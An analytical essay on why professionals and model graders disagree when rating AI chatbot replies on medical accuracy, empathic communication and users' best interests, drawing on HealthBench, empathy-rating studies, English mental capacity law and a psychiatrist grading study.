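Some of the disagreement may come from physicians who are strict about particular criteria, as one psychiatrist was about AI disclaimers. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this strictness, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half and the residual stayed the same. Such strictness would then account for about 8% of all variance, or an eighth of the disagreement, and the share for real differences between cases would rise to about 30%. I would treat the 8% as a guess, since physicians graded different cases, and a physician who happened to see worse replies on a criterion would look strict about it.

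### Attempts to predict disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that predict which cases physicians disagree on, and mostly didn't find any. They had a language model sort the conversations into medical specialties, and none of 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement rates. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases. Grading within one's own specialty made no detectable difference either, but this test was weak because the data don't give the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer them from the cases each physician graded.

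They also tested whether the wording of the criteria affected disagreement. Three language models classified each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more on normative criteria, but the effect was small, and the models' classifications often differed. One model classified 71% of the criteria as normative and another classified 91%.

Adding HealthBench's own categories, such as theme and axis, reduced the residual by about 0.1%. The model already had a term for each criterion, so categories that mostly describe the criteria had little left to explain. The small reduction therefore doesn't show that the categories are unrelated to disagreement. Disagreement rates do differ between themes, from 19.2% for responding under uncertainty to 30.0% for seeking context.

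Finally, Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from the text. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Predictors using simple features such as length and wording reached 0.58. Those using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a long list of numbers, reached 0.485, no better than guessing.

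These results look worse than they are, because whether two particular physicians disagree is partly chance. With a disagreement rate of 22.5% and two labels per case, even someone who knew exactly how the whole profession would split on every case could explain at most about 35% of the variance in disagreement and reach an AUC of at most about 0.85. A feature that explains 3% of the variance should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 35% or less, though an AUC of 0.58 is still poor.

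### Borderline replies

Physicians disagreed less about good replies than about middling ones. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" labels. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases when that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% when it was below 50%. The fitted curve is an upside-down U, with the most disagreement in the middle. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies.

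Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because quality and disagreement come from the same labels. Two physicians who disagree produce one "met" and one "not met", which pulls the measured quality towards 50%. If nearly all the labels are "met", there is little room for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore recalculated quality without the labels it was meant to predict. The curve then explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%, and they warn that some overlap may remain.

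I'm also less sure about clearly bad replies than about clearly good ones. The 38.5% covers everything below the halfway mark, so it mixes terrible replies with nearly average ones. Since 77% of all labels were "met", there were probably few terrible replies to learn from.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

Physicians separately tagged 711 of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Some lacked information that the user could have supplied, or were ambiguously phrased. Others were uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer.

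| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians had more than twice the odds of disagreeing when context was missing, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. They also disagreed more often on cases where the conversation was separately tagged as lacking enough context (35.3%) than on those where it was tagged as having enough (25.8%).

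Physicians can grade the same reply differently because they imagine different patients. For example, a user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with "my blood pressure tablets" without naming the tablets or mentioning age or kidney disease. The model asks for the name of the tablets and gives some general advice. A physician who pictures a healthy 45-year-old may think the reply asked for enough information, while one who pictures a frail 80-year-old may think it should have asked for more.

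Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the tags explain only about 3% of the variance, so fixing the conversations would leave most of the disagreement in place. The disagreement rates suggest a larger effect. Physicians disagreed on about 1,640 of these 8,526 cases. If the cases with missing context had the same disagreement rate as cases with no uncertainty, there would be about 500 fewer disagreements, a reduction of 31%. The two figures are compatible because a feature can be involved in many disagreements and still poorly predict which individual cases will be disputed.

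The 31% figure rests on the assumption that the missing context causes the extra disagreement. But the comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant, and some criteria are harder to judge than others. Judging whether a reply asked for the right information is probably harder than judging whether it recommended seeing a doctor. If conversations with missing context more often have harder criteria, adding the missing details would reduce disagreement less than the figures suggest.

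The null result for medical uncertainty shows that unsettled medicine doesn't make replies harder to grade on these criteria, which is good news for HealthBench. But the physicians could still disagree about which treatment is best, since they were judging only whether a reply met a criterion, such as acknowledging that the evidence is unclear.

### Asking the same person twice

About 60% of the variance in the labels is therefore pattern noise, including occasion noise, and HealthBench's data can't separate the stable part from the inconsistent part. Suppose one physician marks a case "met" and another marks it "not met". They may have different standards, and each would give the same answer every time. Or both may answer "met" three times out of four, and the second happened to answer "not met" this time. One label from each physician is consistent with both explanations. Adding physicians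 wouldn't help, because a 7–3 split among ten is also consistent with both. The only direct test is to show the same physician the same case again, and no physician in HealthBench's data judged a case twice.

In one American study, 115 pathologists each examined 60 breast biopsy slides and sorted them into four diagnoses. Their diagnoses matched those of a panel of three experts 75.3% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal but non-cancerous cells. In a related study, 49 pathologists examined the same slides again at least nine months later.

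| Diagnosis | Agreement with own earlier reading | Agreement with another pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

On atypia, a pathologist agreed with their own earlier reading only slightly more often than with a colleague's. The share of disagreement that comes from inconsistency is the rate at which pathologists disagree with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other. For atypia that is 47/57, or 82%, and for the other diagnoses it is between 70% and 76%. These figures are rough because the agreement rates are calculated separately for each diagnosis, but they suggest that most of the disagreement between these pathologists did not come from settled differences of opinion.

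Borgohain and Mariathas use the atypia result to guess that occasion noise could be 20–40% of HealthBench's residual. That would be roughly a quarter to a half of the disagreement left after removing the real differences between cases. The pathologists' figures would support a higher guess, but a slide is very different from a chatbot's reply, so I wouldn't put much weight on either number.

Surgeons also sometimes change their own judgments. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same situations at different times. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed.

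Some people are also much less consistent than others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed data from four people who had judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. How often someone rejected their own earlier answer depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the item. A sample of four is thin evidence, but it is a reason to test the consistency of many physicians rather than a few.

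### Separating stable opinions from slips

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to use a limited number of repeat ratings to estimate what people would say without their inconsistencies. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the probability that any one label differs from it. On a yes-or-no question, someone contradicts themselves when exactly one of two labels is a flip, so

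self-disagreement rate = 2f(1 − f)

Gordon and colleagues measure self-disagreement on groups of similarly contested items, solve for f, and then correct the observed split:

corrected share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

In their example, six of ten people call an online comment toxic. On similarly contested comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. Correcting for these flips changes the share who call the comment toxic from 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65, so most of the disagreement about this comment seems to be real.

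The same was true across the whole set of comments. Gordon and colleagues tested an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's answer. Its AUC against individual people's labels was 0.70 before the correction and 0.73 after it, still far below the perfect score it would get against majority labels. On a set of web pages rated for adult content, the correction raised the ideal classifier's accuracy from 79.1% to 79.5%, so nearly all of that disagreement was stable. People seem to have settled but different views about what is offensive, whereas pathologists looking at atypia often don't have a settled view.

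The method may not remove all of the inconsistency in each person's answers. Gordon and colleagues checked it on comments that the same people had labelled at least three times, which made each person's primary label easier to identify. The correction closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap between the raw results and the results based on those primary labels. The method also treats a person's less frequent answer as an error, which Gordon and colleagues acknowledge is not always right. Someone who is torn may accept either answer, depending on which part of the text they focus on.

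A version of the method for data without repeat ratings predicts each person's labels from those of people with similar labeling habits. It works poorly when a person's opinions are stable but unlike anyone else's, or when each item has few labels. Most HealthBench cases have only two labels, so this version is poorly suited to it.

The flip-rate formula shows that the existing data fit both inconsistent labeling and different standards. If all physicians agreed on the primary label for each case but departed from it about 13% of the time, they would disagree on 22.5% of cases, as HealthBench's physicians did. A 13% flip rate is plausible, since the average for the toxic comments was 12%. But perfectly consistent physicians with different standards could also disagree on 22.5% of cases.

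Borgohain and Mariathas make testing physicians' self-consistency their highest priority for future work, and the study would not need to be complicated. If physicians reversed their own judgments on 5% of cases, this inconsistency would account for 22% of the disagreement between them. If they did so on 18%, it would account for 80%.

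## Judging how well a model communicates

HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5% is an average over very different criteria. A rater can check whether a reply asks a question, gives advice or paraphrases what the person wrote just by reading it. But to judge whether the person would feel understood, or whether the tone suits someone who is frightened, the rater has to imagine how a reader would react, and two raters may imagine different readers. Professionals tend to agree more about what they can see in the text than about what they have to infer, though there are exceptions. The person who received the message may also disagree with all the professionals.

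### Three experts and 21 questions

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared ratings of 200 text conversations in which one side shares a problem and a person offers support. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, and each dataset came with its own framework, or set of questions:

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, about understanding, relevance and fluency, on a five-point scale.
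- EPITOME has three, about warmth, exploring the person's experiences and communicating an understanding of them, on a three-point scale.
- Perceived Empathy has nine on a seven-point scale. Six ask how the reply would make the person feel, and the others cover emotional support, practical advice and effort.
- Lend an Ear has six on a five-point scale, covering three things a supporter should do and three to avoid.

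Three communication scholars, all co-authors of the paper, answered all 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales in which a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Between pairs of experts it ran from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. These are the medians for some of the questions:

| Question | Framework | Expert kappa |
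|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice or help | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 |
| Explores the person's experiences | EPITOME | 0.76 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | Lend an Ear | 0.70 |
| Encourages the person to say more | Lend an Ear | 0.69 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | 0.69 |
| Would make the person feel validated | Perceived Empathy | 0.65 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 |
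| Paraphrases to show understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 |
| Validates the person's emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 |
| Communicates an understanding ("interpretations") | EPITOME | 0.29 |
| Is fluent and easy to understand | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 |

A rater can point to each of the top five in the text. Kumar and colleagues conclude that experts agree most where there are clear linguistic or behavioural markers, and least where they must judge the supporter's intentions or the other person's feelings.

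Three of the questions don't fit this pattern. A paraphrase is visible in the text, but the experts agreed only moderately about it, perhaps because they also had to judge whether it showed understanding. Fluency should be easy to judge, but its kappa was low, which may be because nearly every reply was easy to read. Judging whether a reply "would make the person feel validated" means guessing at someone's feelings, yet the kappa for that question was 0.65.

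The scale may partly explain that last result. Squared weights penalize a one-point gap much less on a seven-point scale than on a three-point one, so comparisons between frameworks are rough. Within EPITOME, where every question uses a three-point scale, agreement was still much higher for explorations (0.76) than for interpretations (0.29).

### Separate scales, one impression

The overlap between the Perceived Empathy questions is another likely reason for the good agreement on "validated". Kumar and colleagues measured overlap with the variance inflation factor:

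VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in one scale that the other scales in the framework can predict. A VIF of 10 means that they predict 90% of it. The figure was above 10 for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy scales and for all three in Empathetic Dialogues.

An expert who thought a reply would make someone feel validated nearly always thought it would also make them feel affirmed, accepted and seen. The kappas for the six questions about feelings, all between 0.55 and 0.65, are therefore closer to one finding than to six separate ones. The experts probably formed a general impression of how warm the reply was and used it to answer each question, which psychologists call a halo effect.

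Raters can agree more easily on a general impression of warmth than on any of its supposed components. But overlapping scales can't measure those components separately. A rater should give a kind reply that misses the point a high mark for "cared for" and a low one for "understood". The VIF was above 10, so such differences must have been rare or small. Averaging the nine scales also gives general warmth far more weight than practical advice.

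### One reply under two frameworks

Suppose a user writes that their manager criticised them in front of the whole team and they can't stop thinking about it. The model replies that this sounds humiliating. It then tells the user, who hadn't asked for advice, to write down what happened, ask for a private meeting and get some exercise.

Perceived Empathy treats practical advice as a form of support, so a rater might give the reply 7 out of 7 for practical advice and 5 on each of the other eight scales. Lend an Ear treats unsolicited advice as a fault. The same rater might give the reply 4 out of 5 for validating emotions, 2 for showing understanding, 1 for encouraging the person to say more, and 5 for unsolicited advice, where a higher score is worse. The reply avoids the other two faults, dismissing emotions and shifting the focus to the supporter.

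Each total is the average of a framework's marks, with marks for faults reversed and the lowest possible mark set to 0%. The second row gives the totals if the model leaves out the advice and every other mark stays the same.

| | Perceived Empathy | Lend an Ear |
|---|---|---|
| Names the emotion, then gives advice | 70% | 50% |
| Names the emotion only | 59% | 67% |

Removing the advice lowers one total and raises the other, without the rater changing their mind about anything in the reply. These totals are only an illustration, because Kumar and colleagues keep the scales separate. Experts agree well about how much advice a reply gives, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.69 on the two advice questions. The totals conflict because the people who designed the frameworks disagreed about whether advice helps, and better agreement between raters would not resolve that. A developer who trained one model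 on each total would get two models that communicate differently, and could report good rater agreement for both.

### Patients and professionals

Ratings of how a reply would make someone feel can be checked against that person's own ratings. For the six Perceived Empathy questions about feelings, the people who had shared their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. The experts' ratings had a median kappa of only 0.11 with theirs. Crowdworkers, people paid small sums online to rate the conversations, agreed with them more closely, at 0.33.

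The crowdworkers' agreement with the recipients may overstate how well they judged the replies. Both groups gave high marks, and weighted kappa falls when one group is stricter than the other, so shared generosity would raise their agreement even if they ranked the replies differently. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both groups inflated their ratings out of politeness. Even so, professionals using these scales have to predict a recipient's reaction, and they agreed with each other far more than with the recipients, which shows how a scale can be fairly reliable without being valid.

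Medical researchers have found similar gaps in consultations with human doctors. For *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016) filmed consultations in England and had patients rate the doctor's communication immediately afterwards. Four physicians who taught communication skills then scored 56 of the films. The correlation between the patients' scores and the physicians' average was 0.29.

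Noise in the physicians' scores explains little of the disagreement. A single physician's score had a reliability of about 0.46, but the average of four reached 0.77, and correcting for the remaining error raises the correlation only to 0.33. The disagreement was concentrated in the consultations the physicians rated poorly. In the highest third by physicians' scores, 15 of 18 patients gave at least 75 out of 100, but so did 8 of 19 in the lowest third.

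Burt and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that some patients noticed poor communication but didn't want to criticise their doctor. They also point out that the two groups may be judging different things. The physicians assess whether the doctor followed good practice, whereas patients report how the consultation affected them, which depends partly on their history with the doctor and on things a film wouldn't show.

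Asking doctors about their own communication gives no better match. *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication* (Röttele, Schlett and colleagues, 2021) uses ratings from 32 German GPs and 252 of their patients. Only 1% of the variance reflected general differences in how well the GPs communicated. About a third came from the combination of who was rating and what they were rating. GPs gave higher marks than patients for sharing decisions but lower marks for openness and satisfaction. Each GP gave one overall rating for all their patients, which probably widened the gap. Röttele and colleagues recommend training raters and using questions that require little inference when the rater's own perspective is not of interest.

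### Who finds a model's replies empathic

When a model writes the replies, the choice of rater can reverse the result. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer the questions in 4,257 records of written consultations between Chinese cancer patients and their oncologists. Separate panels of three oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated the original replies and GPT-4's for empathy on a five-point scale. The table gives the share of replies that received one of the top two marks.

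| | Oncologist panel: doctors | Oncologist panel: GPT-4 | Patient panel: doctors | Patient panel: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms and results | 6% | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions | 30% | 47% | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists thought GPT-4 was more empathic than their colleagues, but the patients thought the opposite, especially about treatment decisions. On those decisions, patients rated 51% of GPT-4's replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the doctors'. A halo effect may also contribute, since a patient who doesn't trust an answer about their treatment may not find it caring either. The patients on the panel hadn't sent the original messages, so like the oncologists they were imagining someone else's reaction, although from closer experience.

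Most studies favour the models. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis, found 15 studies of empathy, and in 13 of them raters scored chatbots significantly higher than clinicians. However, the raters were proxies who judged only the text. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, another review, reports that the models' advantage holds whether the raters are patients, clinicians or third parties. The patients in Bai and colleagues' study therefore look like an exception, and their responses don't show that patients generally dislike model-written replies.

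Ratings from real recipients of a model's messages are rarer. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, before an urgent care appointment. Three physicians then rated each of 98 transcripts. Their median rating was the highest possible for empathy in 92 transcripts, and for seeking and addressing the patient's concerns in all 98. The patients also rated AMIE mostly favourably, but lower than the physicians did on all four questions that both groups answered.

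In the English study it was the patients who gave the higher ratings, so one can't convert professional ratings into patient ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Another limitation is that physicians gave almost every AMIE conversation full marks, so their marks can't be used to identify the conversations that left a patient dissatisfied.

Recipients also respond to things outside the text, such as who they are told wrote it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Respondents preferred AI-written replies to human ones by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, but they were less satisfied when told that an AI had written the reply than when told that a human had. A rubric that covers only the words of a reply would not measure this effect.

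Recipients also don't always notice what helps them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) studied chatbots that coach people to exercise. Some users rated the deliberately unempathetic chatbot as the most empathetic, yet the paper concludes that users benefited from greater empathy on measures such as whether they intended to follow the advice. This evidence is only suggestive, because it is correlational and a language model scored the empathy.

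Whose judgement should count therefore depends on the question. Recipients can best say whether they felt understood, and professionals can best judge whether a reply checked the person's understanding or explained the options. Neither group's ratings can establish whether the conversation helped the person.

### Examiners in clinical skills tests

Medical schools have graded communication for decades, often with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between timed stations and talk to actors playing patients. In *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty*, 32 trainee doctors went through six communication stations. At each station, a specialist in the subject, another faculty member and the actor scored the trainee.

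| Examiner | Reliability across stations | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist faculty | 0.75 | 49.2 |
| Other faculty | 0.78 | 53.7 |
| Actor playing the patient | 0.78 | 65.2 |

The reliability figures measure how consistently trainees scored from one station to the next, not whether the three groups agreed. Each group's scores were reasonably consistent, but with any pass mark between 54 and 65, the average trainee would pass if graded by the actors and fail if graded by either faculty group.

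In *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination*, students faced different scenarios built around the same complaint. Differences between scenarios had a small effect on grades compared with differences between raters.

Exam scores may be consistent and still not reflect how well someone communicates in practice. *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* compared physicians' OSCE results with ratings of their communication during supervised work. Scores were reliable within each station, but scores on the same checklist item varied greatly between cases, and the exam ratings did not correlate significantly with the workplace ratings. A model's scores may also vary between cases, so a developer would need several raters and many different conversations to establish how well it communicates.

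### Uneven reliability in model graders

Kumar and colleagues also had three language models rate the conversations, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for their main results. Gemini's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the experts' kappas with each other correlated at 0.67 with their kappas with Gemini, but at only 0.17 with their kappas with crowdworkers.

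Gemini had some advantages. Its instructions contained guidance on empathic communication, including a warning against unsolicited advice, and three examples scored by the experts. As in the MedHELM comparison, it was also judged against a combined rating, here the median of the three experts' scores, so a kappa of 0.60 doesn't show that Gemini was as good as an expert.

Crowdworkers gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and the two groups often read the same sentence in opposite ways. When one supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts considered it dismissive. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three cited it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding.

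Laypeople do better when they compare conversations side by side. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants chose which of two conversations showed better empathic communication, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.75 with a model grader's scores. When the model's scores differed by only one point, people's choices were close to chance. Some of the crowdworkers' poor agreement with experts may therefore come from how they use rating scales rather than an inability to recognise a clearly better reply.

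The models' most worrying failure was in judging whether replies dismissed emotions. The experts had a median kappa of 0.49 with each other, but Gemini reached only 0.17 with them, and the other two models did no better. Dismissive replies may be rare, which would lower kappa, but the experts rated the same conversations and apparently noticed something the models missed. The failure matters to users because a grader that overlooks dismissive replies can't help developers remove them.

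The headline of Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) fairly describes the median but not this question. Newer work also reports an average that obscures differences between questions. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) tested a later model, gpt-oss-120b, on the six Lend an Ear questions and reports a mean kappa of 0.58 with the expert median, equal to the best pair of experts. The mean combines 0.76 for unsolicited advice with 0.35 for dismissing emotions. A developer who saw only the mean might trust the model equally on both, although it judges the first well and the second poorly.

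## Judging what is in a person's best interests

A reply can be warm and easy to follow and still leave the person worse off. Suppose a user tells a model that they have lost £4,000 gambling and wants help writing a message that asks their sister for a loan without saying why. A persuasive message would give the user what they want, and praise for their courage in asking would probably please them. The safest reply may be to refuse and give the number of a gambling helpline, but the user might then close the chat and write the message alone. A best-interest judgement considers what would be good for this person overall, which depends on how urgent the debt is, whether they are still gambling and how the sister would react.

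### The test in English law

Doctors, carers and courts make best-interest judgements for people who can't decide for themselves, such as some patients with dementia. In England and Wales the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs these decisions. Under section 4, the decision-maker must:

- consider all the relevant circumstances, and not go merely by the person's age, appearance or condition
- consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity (the ability to make the decision), and when
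- involve the person as far as is practicable
- consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values
- take account of what carers and others close to the person think, where it is practicable and appropriate to ask them

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define best interests. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, no factor has priority over another, and the decision-maker has to balance them all. The notes also distinguish the test from "substituted judgement", which depends only on what the person would have wanted. Under the best interests test, the person's wishes count but are not decisive on their own. Anyone other than a court complies with section 4 if they follow its steps and reasonably believe that the decision is in the person's best interests. Two doctors could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same patient and both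 comply.

The UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013) concerned a man who had spent months in critical care after an infection and then had a stroke. In September 2012 the hospital asked for a ruling that it would be in his best interests to withhold painful treatments, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation, if he got worse. His family disagreed, because he still seemed to enjoy their visits. The trial judge sided with the family, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the hospital in December, ten days before he died.

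The Supreme Court held that the judge had been entitled to decide as he did, but that by December the patient had declined so much that the opposite decision was right. It rejected the Court of Appeal's reasoning, which had relied on what a reasonable patient would think. It said decision-makers must consider the individual patient's welfare "in the widest sense, not just medical but social and psychological".

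Most people who write to a chatbot are in a different legal position. The Act presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that they can't. The Act doesn't permit anyone to overrule the gambler in the example. For grading, it is mainly useful as a list of what someone would need to find out before judging another person's interests, but a professional who reads one message and one reply can find out almost none of it.

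### Imagining the person

A grader who can't ask about the person has to imagine them. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Physicians grading HealthBench conversations may disagree for the same reason when context is missing.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's safety grades change when it has information about the user. The questions were general ones about health and money, based on Reddit posts, and the answers came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, where high vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.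 OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. Scores for low-vulnerability clients were between 5 and 6. At medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower, while the score for financial advice stayed roughly the same.

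Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human experts, and a model that has just read a list of someone's misfortunes may mark an answer down more readily than a doctor would. The two-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how much human raters would lower their scores. But if they react even half as strongly, two professionals with identical standards could differ by a point just because they imagine different users.

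In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap between the generic scores and the scores for particular clients by supplying the missing details themselves. They added one, three or five facts about the client to the question, chosen either by how relevant professionals thought them or by how likely users said they would be to mention them. Neither way of choosing the facts fully closed the gap.

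Giving graders the user's full profile creates a different problem, because they would be marking the model on facts it was never given. The Act limits "relevant circumstances" to those the decision-maker is aware of and could reasonably regard as relevant. By that standard, a model that hasn't been told about a user's kidney disease hasn't misjudged their interests by recommending ibuprofen, though it may have been careless not to ask.

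### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how professionals judge these questions. They wrote 90 messages about ten risks, including suicidal thoughts, delusions, continued drug or alcohol use and hopelessness. Each risk appeared at three levels of severity and three of directness. In the least direct message about problem drinking, for example, the user mentions only an "elaborate" after-work routine, bad mornings and looks from their wife. In the most direct one, the user reports heavy drinking and says their wife keeps asking if they are becoming an alcoholic.

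GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages. In the 90-minute training session, the three psychiatrists went through the scales, practised on other replies and discussed where their marks differed. Each then graded all 360 replies alone on eight scales, without knowing which model had written which reply. All the scales run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a high mark for harm means the reply is unlikely to cause harm.

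| Scale | ICC, single rater | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
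| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is in the range that Jafari and colleagues call "poor". None of the scales directly measures the user's best interests, but the two harm scales and the scales for boundaries and practical encouragement each cover part of the question.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three marks from their mean. It was 0.602 points for replies to people with hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. For the other six risks it was between 0.461 and 0.495, with ADHD the lowest. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

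### Three professional standards

After the grading, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that each had a different professional standard, meaning a settled view of what good conduct requires.

Psychiatrist A, who specialises in children and adolescents and has four years' experience, first asked of any reply, "could this hurt someone?" The psychiatrist generally passed replies that did no harm, even if they missed a chance to help.

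Psychiatrist B, who has treated adults for 13 years, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. For example, B would count a reply as a failure if it was so cold or generic that the person closed the chat and didn't try again, even if every sentence in it was safe.

Psychiatrist C, who had eight years' experience with adults and children, emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. A reply that works in one community may be wrong in another, and the model has no information about how isolated the user is or whom they can turn to. C therefore wanted the model to state its limits.

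Suppose a model answers the direct message about drinking with a correct but flat list of ways to cut down, and suggests talking to a doctor. A would check for dangerous advice, such as telling a heavy drinker to stop overnight, and give a high mark if there was none. B might doubt that the user would act on a list like that. C might object that the reply assumes the user has a doctor and can talk openly about alcohol, and that the model never discloses that it is an AI.

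All three concerns belong in a best-interests judgement. The psychiatrists weigh them differently, and English law doesn't rank them.

### Whether the conflict is irreducible

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these disagreements are principled and that better measurement could not resolve them. They describe the boundaries scale as a site of "irreducible normative conflict", but their evidence supports a narrower claim.

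Each standard was represented by only one psychiatrist, so we cannot separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit. All three described their orientation as biopsychosocial (C added "cultural") and practise cognitive behavioural therapy, so their professional profiles would not have predicted much of the difference. Nobody graded the same reply twice, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own grading. The psychiatrists also explained their marks after the grading, in interviews that included a question about why their marks had differed, and people can give a coherent account of marks they gave on impulse.

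Jafari and colleagues' rubric defines 5 on the harm scales as no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave high scores, saw less harm in the replies than the other two psychiatrists did. The paper instead takes these scores to mean that C found the replies especially dangerous, and describes this as part of a unified framework. (If C had used the scale upside down, C would have been rating the typical reply as close to lethal.) B, whose standard centred on engagement, saw the most harm, more than A, who put safety first.

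The average deviation of about half a point is also modest, since two marks of 4 and one of 3 already give 0.44. Jafari and colleagues report that the 0.137-point gap in disagreement between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but this is only one of 45 possible comparisons between the ten risks, and ADHD had the lowest disagreement of all. The clear break between the top four risks and the other six is better evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed more about dangerous subjects, although each risk had only 36 replies.

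The ICC of 0.087 on boundaries is mostly a result of C giving nearly every reply the same mark. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%. By a rough calculation from the published counts and means, the ICC between A and C could not have exceeded about 0.2 even if they had ranked all 360 replies in the same order. Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. That is hardly more than C's overall rate of 92%, so it is not evidence that C disliked the particular replies that A liked.

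Those same marks are the best evidence that A and C apply different standards. C gave the same mark 332 times, so C was applying a rule. An inconsistent rater's marks would have varied. C is the psychiatrist who described insisting on an AI reminder, which fits these marks, and A's marks fit A's more lenient rule. If the two graded the replies again, they would almost certainly disagree in the same way.

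This disagreement is stable but may still be reducible, because part of it comes from the wording of the scale. Level 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while level 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and, when warranted, a referral. A reply that refers the user to a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C seems to have based the grade on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral.

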